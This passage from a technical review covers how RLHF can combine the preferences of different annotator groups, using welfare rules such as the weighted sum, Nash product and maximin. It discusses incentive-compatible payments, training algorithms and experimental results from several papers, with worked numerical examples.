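The first term, which comes from using a median instead of an average, is less well supported. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues have the median approach the average as the number of annotators grows. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but the proof doesn't include that assumption. Without symmetry, the median, like the sign estimator, can fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences, no matter how many annotators there are.

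### Charging annotators for their influence

Another approach keeps the weighted sum and makes lying expensive. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and the company maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

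Sun and colleagues require all reported rewards to be non-negative and to have either the same sum or the same maximum. Even so, a group can usually gain by misreporting. If it values every response above zero but not all equally, it can gain by lowering the score it reports for its least favourite, whatever the other groups report.

Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays for the harm that its presence does to the others:

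payment = best total for the others without this group − total for the others with it.

Suppose a utility of 1 is worth $1 to each annotator in the running example, and there is no penalty. Under the weighted sum, honest reports produce A. Without the majority, the model would give B and the minority would get $30 in total, so the majority pays $30. The minority pays nothing, because the model would give A without it. If the minority exaggerates enough to get C, the majority's total drops from $70 to $42, so the minority pays $28 for a response worth $18 to it. Getting B would cost the minority $70, and B is worth only $30 to it.

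The payment leaves each group with the total value to everyone minus an amount that its own report can't affect, so each group wants the company to maximise the true total. This depends on the objective being a sum of people's values, and Sun and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to the Nash product or MaxMin-RLHF. For the weighted sum with a KL penalty, they prove that any other payment scheme that makes honest reporting best can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

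The scheme tolerates some measurement error. If every estimated reward is within ε of the reported one, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards. Computing the payments takes a lot of computation because the company has to train an extra model for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those extra runs early, which preserves the incentive to be honest but can make some payments negative. Another shortcut is to reuse versions of the main model saved during training, but this gives up the strict guarantee.

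Park and colleagues propose a similar charge for annotators who report the probability that each response is best, instead of picking a winner. In their example, one annotator gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A minimum rule takes the lowest probability for each response and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives ⅓ and ⅔. If the first annotator reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the result is exactly 0.6 and 0.4, however many other annotators there are. With the charge, annotators pay according to how far their reports move the result away from the others' opinions.

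Both schemes make strong assumptions about motives. Park and colleagues assume that annotators want the combined opinion to be close to their own, while Sun and colleagues assume that groups want a high expected reward from the model. Both schemes also assume that people subtract their payment from this benefit and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. A group that cares as much as another but has less money would have less influence. Annotators are normally paid for their work, and Park and colleagues suggest that a company could adjust their pay or a government could tax them. Neither scheme deals with annotators who only want to finish quickly.

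Charging annotators one by one also lets them collude. Suppose all 30 minority members multiply their scores by ten. B then wins by so much that removing any one member's scores wouldn't change the outcome, so none of them pays anything, and the 70 majority members get nothing. Charging the minority as a group would prevent this, but only if the developer knew who belonged to it.

### Throwing away value instead of charging

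Without payments, a rule can discourage misreporting by withholding some of what it could allocate. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) studies how to divide several divisible goods among people. In this setting, no strategyproof rule without payments can always produce the Nash solution, even for two people and two goods.

The Partial Allocation mechanism computes the Nash solution, then gives each person only a fraction of their share. The fraction is smaller for people whose presence reduces the others' value more. If 100 people want the same cake, the Nash solution gives each of them 1%, while the mechanism gives each about 0.37% and discards the remaining 63% of the cake. For a wide class of preferences, everyone gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value they would get from the Nash solution. No strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone more than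 50% of that value.

This method doesn't carry over easily to a shared language model. Cole and colleagues assume that people care only about their own portion, so the mechanism can take something from one person without hurting the rest. Annotators of a single model all get the same answers, so making those answers worse to penalize one annotator would hurt everyone. The method might suit a service that gives different users different answers, or one that divides computing time among them.

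### Do real annotators lie strategically?

The evidence in these papers comes from proofs and simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are theoretical, and Park and colleagues' experiments didn't test their payment scheme. Sun and colleagues used a real language model, Llama-2 7B, but no human annotators. They represented two groups with existing reward models, one for harmlessness and one for humour, and ran a second test with rewards for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. To save computation, they blended models that had each been trained on one reward and chose the final model from those blends.

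In the simulations, a group lied either by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its reward function differed from the other group's. The second lie requires some knowledge of what the other group wants. Both lies gave the liar a better model when there were no payments, but with payments, honesty was best in every case tested. These experiments confirm that the incentives exist in a realistic training setup, but they don't measure how often people act on them.

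To gain by misreporting, an annotator needs a stake in the model's behaviour, some idea of how the developer combines labels, and a guess about what others will report. A contractor comparing answers to thousands of unrelated prompts probably has none of these, but an activist taking part in a public consultation on how a model should discuss abortion might have all three.

Labels alone would rarely expose an annotator who misreports. Someone who picks their favourite 97% of the time instead of 91% looks careful, and someone who hides a preference to exploit maximin looks careless. A more direct test would be to tell randomly chosen annotators that the developer uses different rules, then check whether their labels change.

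## How is a nonlinear rule built into training?

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of a single score, which suits a weighted sum. As shown earlier, scoring responses individually cannot in general reproduce the Nash product or maximin applied to a whole policy. Some researchers still combine the groups' rewards one response at a time, which gives a different rule. Others keep the original rule and optimise a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Both approaches assume honest labels.

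### Separate rewards, with room for error

Zhong and colleagues analyse training with the Nash product from the labels to the finished policy. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function for every group, using all the groups' labels together.
2. Around each fitted function, draw a confidence set containing the reward functions that the group's labels leave plausible.
3. For each candidate policy, calculate the Nash product under the least favourable plausible rewards.
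4. Choose the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest.

Each group's reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. The first step relies on the researchers' assumption that only r combinations of those features matter to anyone, where r is much smaller than d, and that groups differ only in how they weigh those combinations. With 4,096 features, three combinations and 100 groups, the developer has to estimate about 12,600 numbers instead of 409,600.

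Steps 3 and 4 amount to solving

max over π of min over plausible rewards of (u₁(π) × … × u_M(π))^(1/M),

where M is the number of groups and uᵢ(π) is group i's expected utility. The product rises with every group's utility, so the worst case is simply the lowest plausible utility for each group. This makes the algorithm avoid policies that look good only because the labels say little about them.

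Pessimism can also shift utility between groups. Suppose the majority's utilities in the running example are known exactly, while the minority's could be 0.1 lower than estimated under any policy. With headcount weights, the pessimistic Nash outcome moves from (0.70, 0.45) to about (0.65, 0.52). The minority gets more because its data is poorer and it might be worse off than estimated. A weighted sum would select the same policy with or without pessimism.

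Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each group, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The term r² comes from estimating a group's own weights, and the next term from estimating the shared combinations, which uses data from all M groups. The logarithm appears because the guarantee covers every group at once. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's responses.

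Because the algorithm is pessimistic, only the data's coverage of the best policy matters. If the true rewards lie in the confidence sets, the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its pessimistic value. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that value is at least as high as the best policy's. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values.

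No method can guarantee an error below the order of C* × √(r/n), so some loss is unavoidable. The upper bound is too crude to guide a developer's choices. For separate fits, it would have roughly d in place of the first two terms, so it favours the shared fit only when there are many more groups than r² log d. Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and r = 3, for which those two terms add up to about 38, against 24 for separate fits. The shared fit still did better at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. Reward models fitted to pooled labels kept a large gap however much data they had, even when every group had equal total weight. However, the simulated groups satisfied the method's assumptions, and the policies chose among only nine responses to each of three prompts.

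### Why the sum and maximin have the same bound

Replacing the Nash product with the sum or maximin in step 3 leaves the bound unchanged. If every group's estimated utility is within ε of the truth, then the average utility is within ε of its true value, and so is the lowest utility. For small errors, the Nash product, taken as a geometric mean, is off by at most about

ε × (geometric mean of the utilities) × (average of 1/utility).

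The factor multiplying ε is 1 when all groups have the same utility, and about 5 when two groups have utilities of 1 and 0.01. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward, which keeps this factor bounded, and they include the factor in the unstated constant of their theorem.

So all three rules need labels at the same rate, but they may not be equally easy to train. The bound measures each rule's loss on its own scale, and C* depends on which policy is best under that rule. For example, maximin might select a compromise that annotators rarely compared with other responses, while the weighted sum selects a common response with plenty of data.

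The guarantees cover only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. In the running example, this restriction rules out (0.70, 0.45), and the best deterministic policy under the Nash product always gives C. A deterministic policy could still come close to that balance by varying its responses across many similar prompts.

### Combining rewards one response at a time

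Park and colleagues learn a reward function for each annotator in a similar way, then merge the functions before training the policy. Their family of rules from earlier scores each response by averaging exp(α × reward) over annotators, taking the logarithm and dividing by α. When α is close to zero, the score is approximately the average reward plus α/2 times the variance of the rewards. A negative α therefore lowers the score of responses on which annotators disagree, which is why C beat A earlier with α = −1 even though A has the higher average reward.

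Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. Three are continuity, symmetry between annotators and translation independence. Two others require that the score rise when any annotator's reward rises, and that an annotator who is indifferent between two responses not affect which one scores higher. The sixth, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off annotator to a worse-off one not lower the score. It holds only when α is zero or negative, because a positive α raises the scores of responses that annotators disagree about.

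The result is an ordinary reward function, so the developer can train on it with standard RLHF software and no longer needs the separate rewards once the scores exist. Park and colleagues prove that the loss again shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per annotator, and their analysis covers shared features that come from a neural network.

The disadvantage is that these axioms constrain the ranking of single responses, not of policies. As the earlier example of a poor compromise showed, a rule applied to each response can select a policy that every group likes less than a coin toss. Park and colleagues' policies do vary their answers when there is a KL penalty, but not in order to balance the groups. The mixture is set by the strength of the penalty instead of by the groups' utilities, as it would be under the policy-level Nash product. With α = −1, headcount weights and equal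 starting probabilities, the trained policy gives C 53% of the time and A 46% if β = 0.1, and C 83% and A 17% if β = 0.01.

Errors in the learned rewards can also lower a response's score. If annotators agree about a response but the reward models estimate their rewards with independent errors, those errors look like disagreement. When α = −1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the score by about 0.125, so a response that is hard to judge would tend to score lower than an equally good one that is easy to judge.

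### Weights that change during training

Training adjusts the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For the logarithm of the Nash product, with wᵢ for group i's weight and dᵢ for its zero point, that direction is

gradient of Σ wᵢ ln(uᵢ − dᵢ) = Σ [wᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)] × gradient of uᵢ.

The right-hand side is what a developer would use to train on a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, except that each group's weight is divided by its current gain. A developer can therefore run ordinary RLHF on the combined reward

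Σ [wᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)] × rᵢ(prompt, response)

and recalculate the weights as the policy changes. Groups that are gaining lose weight, and groups that are falling behind acquire it. The next table shows this for the running example, with headcount weights, zero points at 0 and the current weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Current policy | Utilities | Majority's current weight | Minority's current weight | Response with the highest combined reward |
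|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | (0.53, 0.53) | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| A and C half the time each | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.47 | 0.53 | C |
| C 75% of the time, A 25% | (0.70, 0.45) | 0.60 | 0.40 | A and C tie |
| Always C | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |

At the Nash outcome, A and C tie, so training does not move the policy in either direction. For the wider family of power means, group i's current weight is proportional to wᵢ × (uᵢ − dᵢ)^(α−1), where uᵢ − dᵢ is the group's gain. The weight is fixed when α = 1 and inversely proportional to the square of the gain when α = −1. As α goes to minus infinity, all the weight goes to the worst-off group.

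The gains in this formula are averages over the whole policy, so the developer has to estimate them from many prompts. If the developer recalculated them from each response alone, training would optimize the average logarithm of each response's rewards, which is response-level aggregation again.

### Aiming at a target

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, update the weights in larger steps. They picture all the utility vectors that would be good enough, for example every vector with a Nash product of at least c. For the power means with α of 1 or less, this target set is convex. The developer then looks for the policy whose utility vector is closest to the target, as follows:

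1. Train a policy on a weighted sum, starting with equal weights.
2. Calculate its utility vector, and average it with the vectors from earlier rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to that average.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next round's weights, rescaled to add up to 1.
5. After the last round, return a policy that draws one of the trained policies at random for each answer.

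A group gets a large weight in the next round if its average is far below the nearest good-enough point. The table applies the method to the running example without a KL penalty. The target is a headcount-weighted Nash product of 0.7, slightly above 0.613, the highest value any policy can reach.

| Round | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Best policy for these weights | Average utilities so far |
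|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Always C | (0.60, 0.60) |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Always A | (0.80, 0.30) |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Always C | (0.73, 0.40) |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | Always C | (0.70, 0.45) |

Each round solves a linear problem whose solution is a single response, but the average of these responses across rounds reaches the Nash bargaining outcome. In later rounds, the average would drift slightly away from that outcome and then return to it.

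If the target c is below the best achievable value, the search can stop at a policy that reaches c but isn't the best. If c is far too high, the nearest policy is no longer the one with the highest Nash product. For example, a target of 10 would lead to about (0.82, 0.27). Distance also depends on the units of each group's rewards, so the method, unlike the Nash product, needs a common unit unless c equals the best achievable value. For maximin, Xiong and Singh prove that if c differs from that value by ε, the worst-off party's utility is at most (√m + 1)ε below the best possible, where m is the number of reward functions.

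The method adapts David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about steering an average towards a convex set. With T rounds, the loss from stopping early is at most of order √(m/T), and estimating rewards from limited labels adds further loss. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the classical guarantee requires an exact best response in every round. Training a neural network gives only an approximate one, and Paxton adds that widely deployed RLHF systems don't work this way.

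Retraining a language model in every round would take a lot of compute. Xiong and Singh avoid this by using a known property of the KL penalty. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for two reward functions, the best policy for their sum with weights λ and 1 − λ gives each response a probability proportional to π₁^λ × π₂^(1−λ). The developer can train one policy per reward function and then combine their probabilities for any weights, but must run all the policies to generate each answer. This practical version averages the weights across rounds instead of the utility vectors. Without a KL penalty, averaging the weights would fail in the running example, because the average weights favour C every time. The method therefore depends on the penalty making the policy change smoothly with the weights.

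In experiments with Llama-2 7B, Xiong and Singh combined existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using α = 0.5 and seven rounds. For harmlessness and helpfulness, their policies were between 0.015 and 0.229 from the target across five sets of weights, compared with 0.56 to 1.53 for training directly on the combined score of each response. For harmlessness and humour, however, combining policies with fixed weights came within 0.006 of their method's result in three of the five cases. The reward models represented qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, and the experiments measured success by the same distance that the method is designed to minimise.

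### Maximin as a search over weights

The lowest number in a list is also the lowest weighted average anyone can make from it, because the lowest average puts all the weight on the smallest number. Maximin is therefore the same as

max over π of min over λ of [λ₁u₁(π) + … + λ_M u_M(π)] − β × KL,

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so under mild conditions the order of the two searches doesn't matter. The developer can first find the weights for which the best achievable weighted sum is lowest, then train a policy with those weights. In the running example without a penalty, the best weighted sum is 0.6 for any majority weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and higher for all others. That minimum of 0.6 is the maximin value.

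Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show how to find the weights without training any policies. For given weights, the best value that any policy can achieve, including the penalty, has the formula

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln(average over reference responses of exp((λ₁r₁ + … + λ_M r_M) / β)).

The developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them with each group's reward model, and searches for the weights that minimise D. There is only one weight per group to find, and because D is convex, the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The developer then trains the policy with those weights in one ordinary run. Older methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the weights, which Huang and colleagues describe as computationally intensive and often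 unstable.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model in the running example outputs A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With equal weights, the trained policy gives the majority an expected utility of 0.82 and the minority 0.22. The search over weights finds 0.40 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, and training with these weights gives each group 0.53. The minority needs the larger weight to offset the reference model's high probability of outputting A.

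The KL penalty is essential here because it gives each set of weights a single best policy. Without it, if A and B were the only responses, the search would select equal weights, under which every policy has the same weighted sum. Training could then end at always giving A as easily as at the coin toss between A and B that maximin requires.

Huang and colleagues designed the method to make a model as helpful as possible while raising its safety score above the reference model's by a set margin, and they mention maximin as another application. Their experiments used one safety constraint, with 128 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the search predicted the trained models' safety improvements well. The sampling could be a weakness for maximin, because if the reference model gives a good compromise only once in a thousand responses, 128 samples have an 88% chance of missing it.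 The search would then choose weights as if the compromise didn't exist.

The Nash product has a similar form if the penalty stays outside the logarithms. For any positive gain g, w ln g equals the minimum over positive λ of λg − w ln λ, plus a constant. The developer can therefore search for the weights λᵢ that minimise the best achievable weighted sum minus Σ wᵢ ln λᵢ. Here the weights λᵢ don't have to add up to 1. Without a penalty, the search in the running example gives weights of 1 for the majority and 2/3 for the minority, which are the implied weights found earlier for the Nash outcome.

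### Practical difficulties

All of these methods require the developer to record which person or group each label came from, so they cannot use a dataset that pools comparisons without that information. Response-level rules need it only until they combine the scores, while policy-level methods need separate reward models or policies throughout training.

When groups supply different numbers of labels, Zhong and colleagues' accuracy bound holds with n equal to the number from the smallest group. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons from a representative sample and one group makes up 1% of it, the guarantee is as weak as if every group had supplied only 100. Recruiting more people from small groups strengthens the guarantee without giving those groups extra influence, because the developer sets the weights separately.

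The Nash product is hardest to train when a group's gain is close to zero. Suppose the developer estimates a group's gain from 100 responses whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error is then 0.03, which is 7% of a gain of 0.45 but 60% of a gain of 0.05. With a gain of 0.05, about one estimate in 20 will be negative, which would train the model against that group. Setting negative values to zero does not fix this. Xiong and Singh clipped rewards this way in the comparison method that trained on combined scores, and they suspect that it did badly because a clipped reward gives the model no signal about how to improve.

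If the zero point is the reference model's behaviour, this problem is unavoidable at the start of training, because every group's gain is exactly zero. The logarithm is then undefined and the weights are infinite. The developer could first train with maximin until every group has gained something, then switch to the Nash product. Adding a small constant to every gain would also work, but it changes which policy is best, as the earlier example showed.

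With the Nash product, it matters whether the developer subtracts the KL penalty before or after applying the rule. For the sum and maximin, the two are equivalent. Xiong and Singh subtract it from each utility first. In the running example with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, always giving C incurs a penalty of 0.11, which is 18% of each group's utility of 0.6. If the minority's scores were half as large, the same penalty would be 37% of its utility, so the minority would look worse off and the policy would shift towards the minority. The Nash product would then depend on the units of the scores. Subtracting the penalty from the logarithm of the product avoids this, but doubling a group's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 then justifies as much drift from the starting model as doubling it from 0.5 to 1.

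## What did experiments on trained models find?

Researchers began testing maximin on trained language models in 2024, mostly with simulated annotators. It helped the minority and left the majority only slightly worse off, but the two groups' wishes were often easy to reconcile. Later studies rely more on data from real people, though some of them don't train a language model.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the limits of a single reward

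Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a theorem about how badly a single reward model must fit a group. A reward model trained on pooled labels learns average choice rates. If all 70 majority annotators choose A over C and all 30 minority annotators choose C, the pooled rate for A is 70%. That is 30 points away from the majority's own rate and 70 points away from the minority's. The smaller a group is, the further the pooled rate lies from its own. For reward models that are linear in a response's features, this gives

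distance between the pooled and the group's reward parameters ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the annotators and D is the largest size a feature vector can have. With two groups, ε measures how much their choice probabilities differ.

A second theorem extends this result to the policy. It gives a lower bound on the gap between what a group gets from the RLHF model and what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The bound is higher when the group is smaller or more distinctive, and when the KL penalty is weaker.

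Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result and propose maximin in response. But no single model, including one trained with maximin, can give conflicting groups everything that separate models would. The theorem is a good reason to fit separate rewards, but it isn't a reason to prefer maximin to the Nash product or a sum with different weights.

The method finds the groups from the labels, provided the dataset records who gave each one:

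1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that makes their labels most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train the policy in small steps, each time raising the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

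The last step puts all the weight on one group at a time, whereas the dual form of maximin finds fixed weights before training. The last step also compares scores from different reward models directly, so the models' arbitrary zero points can affect which group looks worst off.

The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the preference data and wanted positive reviews, while a minority supplied 20% and wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review suited everyone. The experiment shows that training on pooled preferences can miss an outcome that suits both groups, but it doesn't show how to divide the losses when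 no such outcome exists.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. Each of the three datasets had two contrasting groups of 30 training annotators. By the fourth round of clustering, the method had placed every annotator in the right group, but simulated annotators who share a written description are probably much easier to sort than real ones.

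Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on one of the datasets, varying the ratio of majority to minority. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, and accuracy on the majority's rose from 67% to 72%. They report that total accuracy fell from 69% to 57%, but this total counts both groups equally. If we weight the groups by headcount, accuracy is 69% at both ratios. Whether the single reward model got worse therefore depends on how the groups are weighted, as it did with the welfare functions.

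The next table gives the trained models' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4. Each entry lists the first group's win rate, then the second's. The second group is the minority in the 10:1 column.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
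| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minority's win rate was 10 to 15 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 model, and the majority lost nothing. However, Chakraborty and colleagues say the annotators for their own method were evenly split, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the second group's advantage shrinks to 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so most of these differences could be chance. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences and judged the outputs, so the results measure how well a model matches GPT-4's version of each group's preferences.

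Later work found that a separate reward model for a small group has few labels to learn from, which is a problem for the people maximin is supposed to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns features that all the groups share, much as Zhong and colleagues do, so its estimates improve with the size of the whole dataset. It beat MaxMin-RLHF on the minority's average score and win rate, most clearly when the minority was a small share of the data.

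The same paper gives the first estimate of how many more labels maximin needs than ordinary training. The number of extra labels is on the order of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference between groups in how widely their ideal policies spread probability. Halving Δ multiplies the extra labels by 16. The spread matters because the paper proves that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out.

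### Raising the worst-predicted country

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a maximin rule without fitting reward models. Each group has its own DPO loss, which is high when the policy fails to favour the responses the group preferred. The method minimises the highest of these losses. Each time training draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the policy using the new weight. Groups whose losses stay high gain influence, and an adjustment for group size keeps groups with little data from falling behind.

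In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. It also beat a simpler method that corrects only for unequal amounts of data, and its advantage was larger when the groups differed in their patterns of responses as well as in size. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little over standard training when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

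Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on between 309 and 712 questions each from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The baseline was IPO, a variant of DPO that is less prone to giving the preferred response every time. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. It did this by giving more weight to two countries on which the model was already weak before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues warn that a pure worst-case objective may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that adjusts the balance between worst-case and average performance.

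The experiment differs from the running example more than its name suggests. Every prompt included the group's identity, so the model could learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. The countries' preferences competed for influence over the model during training, but the model never had to give every country the same answer. The training data also treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. A view held by 40% of Egyptians would therefore have had no weight if another view was more popular.

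Loss also differs from utility when a group's members disagree among themselves. The group's loss then stays high whatever the model does, and a rule that adds weight to the group with the highest loss will keep favoring that group, even though the model may serve another group worse.

### Who gains and who loses when real preferences conflict?

Wojtowicz and colleagues use choices by real people in four settings to calculate what different rules would give each person, without training a language model. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the model faces a series of choices between two options.

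This turns welfare maximisation into a linear problem. Suppose one answer is warmer than the other by 1 unit and longer by 2, and the model chooses it 90% of the time. That is 0.4 more often than a coin toss would, so the choice contributes 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8) to what Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact. Averaging these contributions over all the choices the model will face gives the impact vector. If someone values warmth at 1 and length at −1, their welfare from this choice is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so they would have been better off with a coin toss. In symbols,

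welfare of person n = θₙ · ψ,

where θₙ lists the person's feature weights and ψ is the impact vector.

Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters, but it is linear in ψ, and the impacts a model can achieve form a convex set with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum therefore means moving as far as possible in the direction of people's average feature weights. In practice, the model always chooses the option with the higher total utility.

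A developer can also set a minimum welfare for every person, which adds a linear constraint. The solution still maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the running example with headcount weights, setting a minimum of 0.45 for the minority raises the minority's weight from 0.3 to about 0.47 and produces the Nash outcome, (0.7, 0.45). The highest minimum that everybody can have at once is the maximin value.

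In this framework, if training and use involve the same questions, ordinary RLHF with a reward model fitted to pooled labels gives everyone the same welfare as following a randomly chosen labeler on each question. This assumes that the deployed model's answers follow the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. Optimising a policy can instead amplify the majority's advantage.

The four datasets cover choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between groups of people in trolley problems, and between responses from language models. The language model data come from Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries, 2,387 of whom had given enough labels to include. The table shows how well each person's fitted weights predicted held-out choices, and how much total welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the best equal-weight sum. The majority margin is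 the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, so a margin of 60 points corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Choices between | Accuracy of fitted preferences | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Model responses | 74.5% | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food recipients | 79.5% | 52 points | 31.0% |
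| Groups in trolley problems | 60.1% | 41 points | 41.8% |

These losses are moderate compared with the theoretical worst case, in which random dictatorship loses almost all the available welfare. That case requires a few people with strong preferences and a large majority with weak preferences the other way, a pattern Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find in any of the datasets. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. In the other two, they often disagreed about which features were good as well.

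For the model responses, the equal-weight sum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum removed these losses but lowered average welfare, the same trade-off as in the example of the hard-to-please annotator, here calculated from real choices. Average welfare fell further as the minimum rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. When one of them left the dataset, the minimum no longer applied to that person, so the model could move back towards the equal-weight optimum, which benefited the others.

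When people's choices were close to deterministic, random dictatorship distributed welfare most evenly in all four datasets. RLHF came second but was much less even. A developer could therefore make welfare somewhat more even without setting minimums, but total welfare would be lower, as shown above.

I would trust the kidney results most. In the trolley problems, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-out choices, so part of the apparent disagreement may be error in the estimates. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this by splitting each person's choices in half and estimating from each half how much each participant's presence helps or harms every other participant. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. I would not use the last two datasets to say which individuals harm which others.

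Another check allowed the value of a feature to rise or fall at a changing rate. This predicted choices better on both measures only in the kidney dataset, where a developer who assumed a constant rate would lose about 1% of total welfare. In the other datasets, the loss was at most 4%.

The equal-weight optimum favours people who chose consistently, as with other sums of fitted scores. The study's other comparisons involve minimums and random dictatorship, and it reports no results for the Nash product.

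### Whose labels are worth paying for?

A developer who can't afford human labels for every comparison can use a language model to predict the rest. The model will predict some people's preferences more accurately than others', so the choice of whom to ask affects whose preferences reach the training data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a welfare function to this problem.

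They give each person a utility for the accuracy of their labels. It equals 1 minus the average squared error, and a label that the developer buys has no error. They then maximise a welfare function from the same family of power means as before, with a weight for each person and an exponent α. (They call the exponent ρ.) At each step, the method buys the label with the highest value of roughly

expected error × person's weight × (person's utility + 0.5)^(α−1).

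With α = 1, only the error and the weight matter. With α = −5, someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone with a utility of 0.87. The developer doesn't know the errors before buying the labels, so the method estimates them from the predictions of three other language models. Buying one label at a time in this way maximizes estimated welfare for the budget.

The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset that contains synthetic preferences for invented people with written profiles. The method acquired a label by revealing the dataset's answer. The next table gives the average utility of the labels, as a percentage, for the African collection when the method could acquire 20% of them. The priority group is a random 10% of the profiles.

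| Method | Everyone | Worst-off 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy no labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Buy labels at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare rule, equal weights, α = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare rule, double weight for the priority group, α = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across the four main collections, the weights had a much larger effect than the exponent α. With α = 1, doubling the priority group's weight raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and gave this tenth of the population more than a third of the purchased labels. With equal weights, lowering α from 1 to −5 improved the worst-off tenth by less than 0.3 points. Lowering α had a larger effect when the priority group had double weight. It gave that group fewer labels, and the worst-off tenth gained 1.2 to 1.5 points.

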